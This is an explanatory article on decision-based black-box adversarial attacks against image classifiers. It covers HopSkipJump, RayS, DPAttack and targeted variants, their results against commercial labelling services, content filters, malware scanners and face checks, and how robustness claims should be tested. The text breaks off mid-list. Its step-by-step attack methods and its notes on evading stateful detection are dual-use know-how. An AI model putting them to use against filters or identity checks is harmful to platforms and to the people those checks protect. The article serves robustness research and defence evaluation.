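# Decision-Based Black-Box Attacks: Whether Deployed Models Can Be Defended, and What Vendors Should Report About Robustness

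## What is a decision-based attack, and which systems are exposed to it?

A decision-based attack causes a machine-learning model to make errors by sending it altered inputs and using only its final answers. The attacker has no copy of the model and sees no confidence scores. For example, if a website's picture filter rejects an upload, the attacker alters the picture slightly and tries again, using each acceptance or rejection to guide the next change. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) named the category and introduced the first such attack that worked on large image-recognition networks. Many later authors call this a "hard-label attack".

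Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input a label from a fixed set. A spam filter has two labels, and an image classifier may have a thousand. Most classifiers compute a confidence score for every label, often as a percentage, and then return the label with the highest score. A decision-based attacker sees only the returned label, which carries little of the information in the scores.

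The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) terminology guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies these attacks as evasion, in which the attacker tampers with the inputs to a finished model. Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the model's training, is a separate subject.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness values of 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.45, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A toy classifier computes a score, s, by adding the first and third values and subtracting the second and fourth. It labels the image "cat" if s is above 0 and "dog" otherwise. Here s = 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.05, so the label is "cat".

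Darkening the first and third pixels by 0.02 and brightening the second and fourth by 0.02 lowers s to −0.03 and changes the label to "dog", though a person would hardly notice the difference. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The images for which s is exactly 0 make up the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's answer switches from one label to another. In a real network, the boundary also marks where the label changes, but it is a complicated surface in a space with one dimension for every number in the image.

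Two measures of "slightly" are common. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.02. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(4 × 0.02²) = 0.04. The choice matters because two changes can be the same size under one norm and different sizes under the other. Darkening only the first pixel by 0.04 gives the same L2 norm but twice the L-infinity norm, and it doesn't fool the classifier, because s falls only to 0.01.

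Real images contain far more numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) uses an L2 distance of 10 as a benchmark, which would amount to a typical change of about 0.026 per number at that image size. Its L-infinity benchmark is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of ordinary image files.

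### What the attacker can see

Suppose the toy service also reports its confidence in "cat", computed as 1/(1 + e^(−20s)). The original image scores 73%. After the attacker darkens the first pixel by 0.04, the score is 55% and the label is still "cat". An attacker who sees the score learns that the change helped, but one who sees only the label gets "cat" both times and learns very little until a change crosses the boundary. Decision-based methods therefore start from an input on the wrong side of the boundary and move it towards the original.

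| Attacker's access | What the attacker gets for the original image | Usual name of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The classifier's formula and everything computed from it | White-box |
| All scores | Cat 73%, dog 27% | Score-based |
| Top scores only | Cat 73% | Score-based, with less to go on |
| Labels only | Cat | Decision-based, or hard-label |
| No queries | Nothing | Transfer |

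In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the real one, with few or no queries to it. Some attacks combine rows by using a substitute model to choose promising queries. "Black-box" covers every row except the first, so the term alone gives little information about an attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorts them by the feedback the attacker receives and the data the attacker already holds.

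"Labels only" describes the feedback an attacker receives, and the attacker may have other resources. Brendel and colleagues assume the attacker already has at least one input that the model classifies as the attacker wants, however much it differs from the original. The attacker in *GuidedRay* (2026) also has one or more real images of the category that the altered image is meant to be mistaken for. Such images are easy to find for dogs but harder to find for a particular stranger's face.

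### Goals, budgets and success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is usually harder. In a targeted example from Brendel and colleagues, the attack started with a picture that the model labelled "dalmatian" and altered it over about 10,000 queries until a person would see only a tiger cat, but the model still labelled it "dalmatian". The two goals are the same when a system has only two labels, as most security filters do.

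Two budgets limit the attacker. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to an input, measured in a stated norm. The query budget is the largest number of inputs the attacker may send to the model. *GuidedRay* fixes both budgets and the target label in advance. Other papers leave ε open and look for the smallest change that works, including *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The smaller the change an attack finds with a given number of queries, the stronger it is.

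The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within both budgets. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack succeeds on 60 of those 80. The attack success rate is 75% (60 of 80), and the robust accuracy is 20% (20 of 100).

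An attack's success rate means little without the number of queries allowed and the size of the permitted change to the image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the most any pixel value could change. With the model and this limit held fixed, one version of their attack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, 75% within 200 and 97.5% within 1,000.

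An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. A label-only attacker can also be adaptive, because someone who cannot read a model's weights may still know or guess that the vendor adds random noise or logs queries, and can design the attack accordingly.

### Systems that return little more than a decision

Researchers disagree about how many deployed systems return only a label. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) says that most real-world face recognition systems do, and Xu and colleagues write that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often do. A survey by Suya and colleagues says that most commercial labelling services return scores for a few of the most likely labels, and gives Google's Cloud Vision and the vision company Clarifai as examples. The survey is probably the better guide to labelling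 services, because researchers who propose label-only attacks have a reason to present the label-only case as typical.

Whether a system is label-only depends on the interface that the attacker can reach. An online marketplace might buy a labelling service that returns detailed scores but show its own users only "listing accepted" or "listing refused". Those users would face a label-only system.

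**Image-labelling services** name the contents of a picture. Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, without using the scores that the service returned. The models were harder to fool than laboratory ones, but most of the altered pictures were close to indistinguishable from the originals. Liu and colleagues later attacked four services with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. One version of their attack succeeded on every image at Imagga and Google, on 90% at Baidu and on 75% at Tencent, averaging about 20 queries per success.

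Those attacks were untargeted, and untargeted success is easier to achieve on a service with thousands of labels, because a change to a closely related label may count. A wrong label also does little for the attacker unless something else depends on it, such as a rule that removes listings showing a protected brand.

**Content filters** decide whether an upload may appear on a platform. An attacker who evades one can publish banned material, but the altered picture must still show that material to human viewers. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a commercial detector of sexual imagery that returns a grade from 1 to 5, which is between a score and a label, and they treated a 4 or 5 as a rejection. The detector was much harder to evade than their laboratory models, presumably because a real service accepts only whole-number brightness values, which rules out the finest adjustments. The successful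 changes had a median size of 32/255, four times the laboratory benchmark. They were noticeable but preserved the pictures' overall character.

A successful attack on a **malware scanner** makes a harmful program pass as harmless. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) examines 11 Windows antivirus products whose scanners label a file malicious or benign and give no score. Norms such as L2 are a poor measure of the attacker's changes here, because a few changed bytes can stop a program from running, while a long stretch of added padding may do no harm. The attacker is limited instead by the need to keep the program working. Suya and colleagues note that a malware author may have no way to query the victim's scanner, which would leave only transfer attacks. However, a malware author who can install the same commercial product can query that copy.

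**Identity checks** compare a submitted face with a stored one. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) models such a check as a classifier that returns 1 if the distance between the two faces is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) uses "dodging" to mean making the system fail to match two pictures of the same person, which would help someone avoid a watch list. Impersonation, which is harder, makes the system match two different people and could give an attacker access to someone else's account.

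Some exposed models run on hardware the attacker possesses. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a phone's authentication mechanism and a self-driving system, where hardware protections hide the model but the owner can keep presenting inputs. Suya and colleagues make the same point about models inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, where the attacker cannot read the parameters but can query the model without limit.

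Reported crimes look different from these experiments. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a US identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of others. The same guide describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation. Neither case involved the long search that defines a decision-based attack, and researchers carried out all the successful attacks on commercial labelling services and filters described above. Those attacks show that the systems are exposed, but not how often criminals exploit this.

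### Three meanings of "defended"

A vendor, meaning the organisation that supplies the model or service, can call a system defended and mean any of three things.

The strictest meaning is that **no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget**. The toy classifier allows an exact check. If no pixel may change by more than ε, then s can move by at most 4ε. The original image has s = 0.05, so no change with ε below 0.0125 can alter its label, regardless of what the attacker knows or how many queries they send. That distance is called a certified radius because it is proven that no change within it can alter the model's answer. The same image has no such protection at ε = 0.02, as the example showed.

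Proofs of this kind are much harder to obtain for large networks. Vassilev and colleagues write that randomised smoothing, a leading method, typically certifies only some of the test inputs, and that formal verification scales poorly. A proof also covers only changes within a set budget under its norm. A small L-infinity budget, for example, would not cover the printed eyeglass frames that their guide describes, which misled a face recognition system.

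A weaker meaning is that adversarial examples exist but **nobody can find one without using too many resources**. This claim depends on the best attack known at the time, and attacks improve. Brendel and colleagues' original method needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later work cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. The number of queries also doesn't capture everything an attacker uses up. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) allows queries to be weighted differently, since an upload that a filter rejects may lose the attacker an account, while an accepted one uses up almost nothing.

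The service may also detect the attack and stop it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) notes that decision-based attacks often send up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, which makes detection feasible. After detecting an attack, the vendor can limit the account's query rate, block the account or call in a human reviewer. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred rejected queries are plenty to alert a defender. An attack that needs only 20 queries gives the defender much less evidence.

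A system can be defended in one of these ways and open in another. A service that blocks every suspicious account may still run a model that a tiny change to the input would fool, and a transfer attack could exploit that model without any search for the service to notice. Conversely, *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, is necessary but can be insufficient against decision-based attacks. Monitoring also depends on the vendor receiving the queries, which may never happen when the model runs on a phone or in a car that the attacker owns.

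## How can labels alone guide an attacker to an adversarial example?

As a decision-based attack moves an input towards the original, each label the model returns shows only which side of the decision boundary the input is on. Attacks differ in how they use these labels to choose the next move, and the best can now fool a standard image classifier with hundreds of queries or fewer.

### The Boundary Attack

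The first method, the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, searches at random. An untargeted attack can start from the original picture blended with enough random noise to change the label, while a targeted attack starts from a picture of the target class. At each step the attack proposes a small change that would bring the picture closer to the original. It keeps the change if the model still gives the wrong label, and otherwise tries another. The picture moves along the boundary and slowly comes to resemble the original.

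Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found that the Boundary Attack needs extra queries partly because it discards rejected points, even though they help show where the original label begins. Their attack, HopSkipJump, uses both rejected and accepted points to work out which way the boundary faces.

### HopSkipJump step by step

Let S(x) be the highest score that the model gives to any wrong label, minus its score for the original label. The attacker cannot see S but can see its sign, φ(x), which is +1 when the model gives a wrong label and −1 when it gives the original one. On the boundary S is 0. The gradient of S, the direction in which S rises fastest, is at right angles to the boundary there, so it is also called the boundary's normal direction. Each round of an untargeted attack has three steps:

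1. **Binary search.** The attack queries the midpoint between the current wrong-label picture and the original, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats until it is very close to the boundary.
2. **Estimating the normal.** From the boundary point x, it queries B nearby points x + δu, where δ is a small distance and each u is a random direction of length 1. It then averages φ(x + δu) × u over the B points. Directions that led to a wrong label count as they stand, and directions that led back to the original label count in reverse.
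3. **A step.** The attack moves from x along the estimated normal. In round t it first tries a step equal to the distance between x and the original, divided by √t, and halves the step until the model gives a wrong label. The next round starts from that point.

The estimate works only near the boundary, because elsewhere all nearby points have the same label. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate approaches the true normal as δ shrinks to 0, if S is smooth and x lies exactly on the boundary. But a binary search always stops slightly to one side, and if δ is smaller than that gap, all the sampled points get the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore set δ based on the number of values in the image and the current distance from the original.

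They also subtract the average label, φ̄, before combining the results:

estimate = 1/(B − 1) × the sum of (φ(x + δu) − φ̄) × u

This reduces the random error when more of the nearby points fall on one side than the other. B starts at 100 and grows in proportion to √t, so later rounds get more accurate estimates. If a service returns noisy labels, they disturb both the binary search and the average.

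### One round in two dimensions

Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness p and q, and a model labels it "dog" if 3p + 4q is above 4 and "cat" otherwise. The original image is (0.40, 0.40), where 3p + 4q is 2.8, so the label is "cat". The attacker doesn't know the rule but has another image, (0.90, 0.40), that the model labels "dog".

The first midpoint, (0.65, 0.40), is a cat. So is the next, (0.775, 0.40), while (0.8375, 0.40) is a dog. After about nine queries the attacker knows to within 0.001 that the boundary crosses this line at (0.80, 0.40), which is 0.40 from the original. The attacker then queries four points at a distance of 0.05 from there:

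| Random direction u | Point queried | Label | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, −0.28) | (0.848, 0.386) | Dog | (0.96, −0.28) |
| (−0.60, 0.80) | (0.770, 0.440) | Dog | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| (−0.80, −0.60) | (0.760, 0.370) | Cat | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (0.28, −0.96) | (0.814, 0.352) | Cat | (−0.28, 0.96) |

The average contribution is (0.22, 0.52), or (0.39, 0.92) when scaled to length 1. The true normal is (0.60, 0.80), so the estimate from four labels is about 14 degrees off. Two labels were "dog" and two were "cat", so φ̄ is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing.

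A step of 0.40 in the estimated direction leads to (0.956, 0.768), which the model labels a dog, so the attack doesn't need to halve the step. A second binary search from there back towards the original finds the boundary at about (0.612, 0.541). This point is 0.255 from the original, down from 0.40. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.24 away, so one round of about two dozen queries has come close to the smallest possible distance.

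### The cost of high dimension

Photographs are much harder, because random directions are almost all nearly at right angles to the one that matters. Xu and colleagues give a formula for an estimate of this kind, built from the signs of q random directions at right angles to each other. In an image with d numbers, the average squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

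(1/d) × (1 + 2(q − 1)/π)

A cosine of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means a right angle. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, d is 150,528, and 100 queries typically give a cosine of only 0.02. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 59,000 queries for a single step. HopSkipJump still makes progress because even a slightly useful direction shortens the distance a little, and the attack repeats the step many times.

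Chen and colleagues compared it with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. The figures are median L2 distances from the original, so lower is better:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

In the untargeted case, HopSkipJump got closer with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000.

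### Searching for the shortest direction

A second family of attacks searches over directions from the original input. For a direction v of length 1, let g(v) be the distance from the original to the first wrong label along v. The attacker wants the v with the smallest g(v). Each measurement of g(v) requires a binary search, but it gives the attacker a number to reduce instead of a yes-or-no answer.

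An attack called OPT estimated the slope of g by measuring g in slightly different directions. Each comparison needed several queries, and in the ImageNet test above OPT reached a median L2 distance of 13.91 after 5,000 queries, much worse than HopSkipJump. Its successor, Sign-OPT, needs only one query per comparison. It turns v slightly and queries the point at the old distance g(v). If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and if the label is still the original one, the boundary is farther away. According to Liu and colleagues, Sign-OPT typically combines 200 such tests into each step. Much like HopSkipJump, it uses only the sign of each change, not its size.

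*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) removed the slope estimate. It uses the L-infinity norm, which limits the largest change to any single value. If the classifier's score is roughly linear near the original, the best change under that norm moves every value by the full permitted amount, up or down. The attacker then only has to choose a sign, + or −, for each of the d values. RayS starts with all signs positive, flips some of them, and keeps the flips if the boundary is closer in the new direction, so it doesn't have to try all 2^d patterns.

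Most flips fail, so RayS first queries the new direction at the best distance found so far. If the model returns the original label, the new direction can't be an improvement, and RayS drops it after that one query. If the label changes, RayS runs a full binary search along that direction.

In the four-pixel classifier from the first section, for example, the score s adds the first and third pixels and subtracts the second and fourth, and the original image has s = 0.05. Changing all the pixels equally leaves s the same, and so does moving the first two one way and the last two the other way by the same amount. Neither change reaches the boundary unless a pixel hits the end of the brightness scale.

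Flipping the first sign gives (−, +, +, +), which reaches the boundary at a change of 0.025 per pixel. Flipping the second sign as well fails the fast check. Flipping the third instead gives (−, +, −, +), which passes, and a binary search puts the boundary at 0.0125. Flipping the fourth sign as well fails the check. The earlier arithmetic proved that no adversarial example exists within 0.0125, so this is the smallest change that could work.

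RayS won't always find the best pattern. With enough queries, the basic version is guaranteed only to reach a pattern that no single flip can improve, and reaching a better one may take several flips at once.

ADBA, a later attack, further reduces the number of queries needed for binary searches by comparing two candidate directions without finding the exact value of g for either. It tests both directions at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label, ADBA keeps that direction. If both do, it shortens the distance until one of them stops giving a wrong label or it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

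### How image structure shortens the search

Flipping the sign of the change to each number in a photograph, one at a time, would take 150,528 queries. RayS instead flips signs in blocks, starting with the whole image, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. Neighbouring pixels tend to influence a classifier in similar ways, so one flip can correct many signs. In Chen and Gu's test on ResNet-50, the median successful attack took 296 queries. By then, the search could have divided the image into at most 256 blocks of about 590 numbers each.

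Attacks that estimate a normal direction can use the same regularity. Xu and colleagues describe several, including QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump that can restrict its random directions to smooth, low-frequency patterns. If each random number covers a 4 by 4 square of pixels, the search has 9,408 dimensions instead of 150,528, and by the formula above, 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.08 instead of 0.02. However, that cosine applies only to the part of the gradient that such coarse patterns can represent. If the patterns were arbitrary, that part would have a quarter of the gradient's length, which would cancel the gain. The restriction helps because gradients on real images contain more smooth structure than chance would give.

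DPAttack (Liu et al.) uses the image's structure to choose a starting direction before it sends any queries. It divides the image into small blocks and describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG does. It then generates random noise that is strongest in the patterns that vary most across the image, and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance to the boundary along this starting direction was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's and 0.518 for RayS's. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, DPAttack therefore has much less distance left to reduce than the other two.

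The reason for this head start is less certain than the head start itself. Liu and colleagues argue that classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in clean images. Their measurements support this for the two colour channels on ResNet-50, with correlations above 0.9. But the correlation for the brightness channel is only 0.03, and they report that models are much more sensitive to brightness than to colour. Starting from runs of alternating + and − signs, which is much simpler, also gave an average distance of only 0.108. Much of the advantage may therefore come from simply having blocks of opposite signs, and less from matching them to the picture.

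The search matters as much as the starting point. RayS and ADBA divide the image at fixed places, which can split a useful run of values with the same sign or join two runs that should change separately. DPAttack changes each run as a unit, which leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search, depending on the block size.

Liu and colleagues tested the starting point and the search separately on an adversarially trained network, with 500 queries per image. ADBA's search succeeded on 45% of images from its usual start, but on 37% from DPAttack's start. DPAttack's search succeeded on 50.5% from that same start.

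Gradients are only partly smooth. In the same work, the largest 2% of gradient entries changed sign at almost every pixel in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in vision transformers. A block search therefore cannot copy the gradient in detail, but an attack can succeed with only some of the signs right.

### How far the number of queries has fallen

Liu and colleagues ran these attacks on a ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The figures are untargeted success rates:

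| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15% | 20.5% | 21% |
| RayS | 25% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 66% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack's lead over ADBA is clear at 100 queries, where it fooled the model on 33 more images. At 1,000 queries the difference is eight images, which could partly be chance. HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 23% at 3,000 queries to 21% at 5,000, which suggests that each budget was a separate run and that a difference of a few points means little.

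ResNet-50 is also one of the easier targets. With 500 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 92% of images against ResNet-50, but on 67.5% against SwinV2-T and 62% against DeiT-B, which are both vision transformers. Against ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, DPAttack succeeded on 68% of images and ADBA on 72.5%.

### Why HopSkipJump looks so weak

HopSkipJump was the strongest of the attacks in its own paper, and its poor showing is partly due to the norm. An L2 attack looks for the shortest straight line to the boundary, which changes some values more than others, while the L-infinity norm counts only the largest change. In the two-pixel example, the best L2 change is (0.144, 0.192), which has an L-infinity size of 0.192, but changing both pixels by 0.171 also reaches the boundary. The gap can be much wider in an image with thousands of values.

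HopSkipJump has an L-infinity version, which uses only the signs of its estimated normal. Chen and Gu argue that this and similar extensions were never properly optimised for that norm. Their test used the same model and perturbation budget, but with 1,000 images and 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.9% of the images and RayS on 99.8%.

Small query budgets also put the attack at a disadvantage. With the published settings, one binary search on a photograph of this size takes about 35 queries in the L-infinity version, and the first estimate takes 100 more, so the attack can't complete a round within 100 queries. Liu and colleagues used fewer queries per estimate to give it a fairer chance, but this makes each estimate less accurate.

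Even so, the norm and the budget don't fully explain the difference between the original and later results. Chen and colleagues reported a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 on ImageNet after 5,000 queries, so their attack must have succeeded on at least half of the images at a budget of 0.05, but the later test found a success rate of 21%. In L2, the original median after 5,000 queries was 2.30, but the later test found adversarial examples within a distance of 5 for only 10% of images.

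The two tests used different images and may have used different software or settings, and the published results don't show which of these caused the difference. The table above probably understates what HopSkipJump can do, but the newer attacks are still better. Even in the original results, HopSkipJump's median after 1,000 queries was 0.057, so it had succeeded on fewer than half of the images at a budget of 0.05. The newer attacks succeed on about nine in ten or more at that budget.

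### Help from momentum and substitute models

ARS-OPT, a recent method by Xu and colleagues, also improves how the direction search uses each estimate. It adds momentum, a running record of earlier moves. The method mixes the current direction with the momentum to get a point roughly where the search is heading, and estimates the slope of g there instead of at the current direction. It then updates both the direction and the momentum. Under standard assumptions about the smoothness and shape of g, Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T².

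The proof may not describe real networks well, because their decision boundaries may not meet its assumptions. But in the paper's experiments on ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 images, ARS-OPT and its extension, PARS-OPT, used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier attacks.

PARS-OPT adds a substitute model, which the attacker uses only to choose directions to test. The attacker has full access to the substitute, so they can compute its gradient and add it to the random directions used for the estimate. If the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the real one, the formula above implies that random directions alone would need about 9,500 queries to reach the same cosine on a full-size photograph.

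The attack also measures how much g changes along the suggested direction on the real model. If the suggestion is poor, g barely changes and the direction has little effect on the next move, so a bad substitute wastes a few queries but doesn't ruin the attack. Good substitutes may be hard to find, though. Liu and colleagues warn that methods using a substitute lose much of their advantage when it differs from the real model in architecture or works on different kinds of images. DPAttack and RayS don't need a substitute.

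### Why targeted attacks still cost more

Targeted attacks have improved less. In the HopSkipJump results above, the targeted version had a median L2 distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries, which is worse than the untargeted version's result after 1,000. The region a targeted attack has to reach may be small and far from the original. DPAttack's starting noise contains no information about any target class, so it helps little.

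RayS has the same problem. *GuidedRay* reports that it had no successes in targeted attacks on ImageNet images within 5,000 queries. The difficulty comes before refinement begins, because the attacker must first find a sign pattern that leads to the target class.

The paper's solution is to take the pattern from a real picture of the target class. The sign for each value in the image depends on whether the target picture is brighter or darker there than the original. This discards the size of each difference, so the direction may miss the target class. In a test on ImageNet, about 10% of these directions reached the target class at some distance, compared with 0.5% of directions taken from pictures of other classes.

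Nine in ten directions fail, and similar ones tend to fail together, so the attack needs many different directions. To get each one, it rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the target picture and computes a new sign pattern, which it tests with one query. When a pattern gives the target label, the attack switches to the block flips of RayS to reduce the distance. In 55% of trials on ImageNet, a varied set of 200 patterns contained at least one that worked, compared with 6% for a set made by the block flips of RayS.

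With one target picture and 5,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump. These tests allowed an L-infinity change of up to 0.2, which is four times the limit in the untargeted tests and large enough to be plainly visible in many pictures. With 30 target pictures, success rose to 77.4%. An attacker would therefore gain far more from collecting extra target pictures than from switching from HopSkipJump to the newer method with only one.

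## What does it take to show that a defence works?

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, because a better attack might have succeeded. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this an asymmetry, because an attacker needs only one way past a defence while the defender must show that no attack can succeed. Many published defences have passed their developers' tests and then failed when other researchers attacked them.

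### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a defended model labels 100 test images correctly, and an attack then fools it on 40 of them. Its robust accuracy on those 100 images under the best possible attack is at most 60%, and could be far lower. If a second attack also fools the model on 40 images, and 20 of those are new, the limit falls to 40%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. A developer who reported only the most successful single attack would still claim 60%.

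Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, describe attacks as giving upper bounds on robustness and formal guarantees as giving lower bounds. For the four-pixel classifier, the two bounds were equal at 0.0125 per pixel, but for large networks they can be far apart.

*APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, treats a failed attack with suitable caution. It reports that an adaptive attack called AutoDojo, tried on one model, did little better than the initial attacks. The paper therefore leaves AutoDojo out of its reported stress tests and states that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks.

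### Attacks designed around the defence

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence works if the attack was adaptive. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the developer has fully specified the defence, using knowledge of how the defence works, and limited only by the threat model, the stated conditions under which the defence should hold. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker can design a new attack.

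A rule from computer security is that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret. The threat model for an online service can still assume that the attacker doesn't know the model's weights. Athalye and colleagues argue that, in a convincing threat model, the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to query it.

### The record since 2017

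In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial examples and broke all ten. Many of the detectors missed even adversarial examples that were not designed to evade them.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they disrupted the slope information that full-access attacks follow but left the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. They could not refute the claims made for the other two, which both used adversarial training.

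One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that attacking a larger range of random choices was computationally impossible. When Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, accuracy fell to 0%.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and still circumvented every one. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried and used only well-known tools.

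"Circumvented" covers a wide range of results. Several defences fell to almost 0% accuracy, but one version of a defence built from adversarially trained detectors fell only from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the count doesn't estimate what share of all published defences would fail. Because developers claimed these defences would resist attackers with full access, breaking them doesn't show that someone with only labels and 1,000 queries could do the same. The results do show that a developer's own adaptive test, even after peer review, is weak evidence that a defence works.

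### AutoAttack as a minimum

Poorly chosen attack settings are a common reason for inflated robustness results. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes much of that problem by running a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Three use gradients, and the fourth uses only the model's scores. AutoAttack has become a standard minimum test for image classifiers.

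A model that fails AutoAttack is not robust, but passing doesn't prove that a model is. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences above, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where Tramèr and colleagues' hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples. None of its four attacks works from labels alone, and it can't test whether a service would notice a long series of queries. A vendor whose defence depends on returning only labels or on noticing such queries therefore needs other tests.

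### When a label-only attack beats a gradient attack

An attacker with full access to a model can also run any label-only attack. If a label-only attack finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses within the same perturbation budget, the gradient attack's result overstates the model's robustness. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the model has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow but remains easy to fool. The term "obfuscated gradients" refers to gradient masking caused by the defence's design.

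Suppose the developer of the four-pixel classifier rounds the score s to the nearest 0.01 before choosing a label. A tiny change to one pixel usually leaves the rounded score the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. The developer could report that every gradient attack had failed, even though a change of 0.02 per pixel still changes the label from cat to dog. RayS would easily find such a change because it uses only labels. The rounding also moves the boundary slightly closer to the original image, from 0.0125 to 0.01125 per pixel, since any score below 0.005 now rounds to 0.

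One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to do something similar. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A very small change to the image alters which values are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient at any one point is useless. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its developers reported 50% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope around each point from 20,000 random nearby points, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

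The developers had tested the defence against transfer attacks but not against attacks that query the model directly. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robustness. A decision-based attack that runs until it stops improving can match a gradient attack, and would have been a much better check.

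Transfer attacks can still expose a bad test when they lower accuracy more than the gradient attack does. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven ICLR defences, replaces each brightness value with a string of zeros and ones. A model that combined it with adversarial training had 80% accuracy against the developers' gradient attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and cut accuracy to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

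Gradient masking gives a label-only service no protection, because attacks such as HopSkipJump never use the model's real gradient.

### Checking the test itself

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- single-step attacks beat attacks that take many steps;
- black-box attacks beat white-box attacks;
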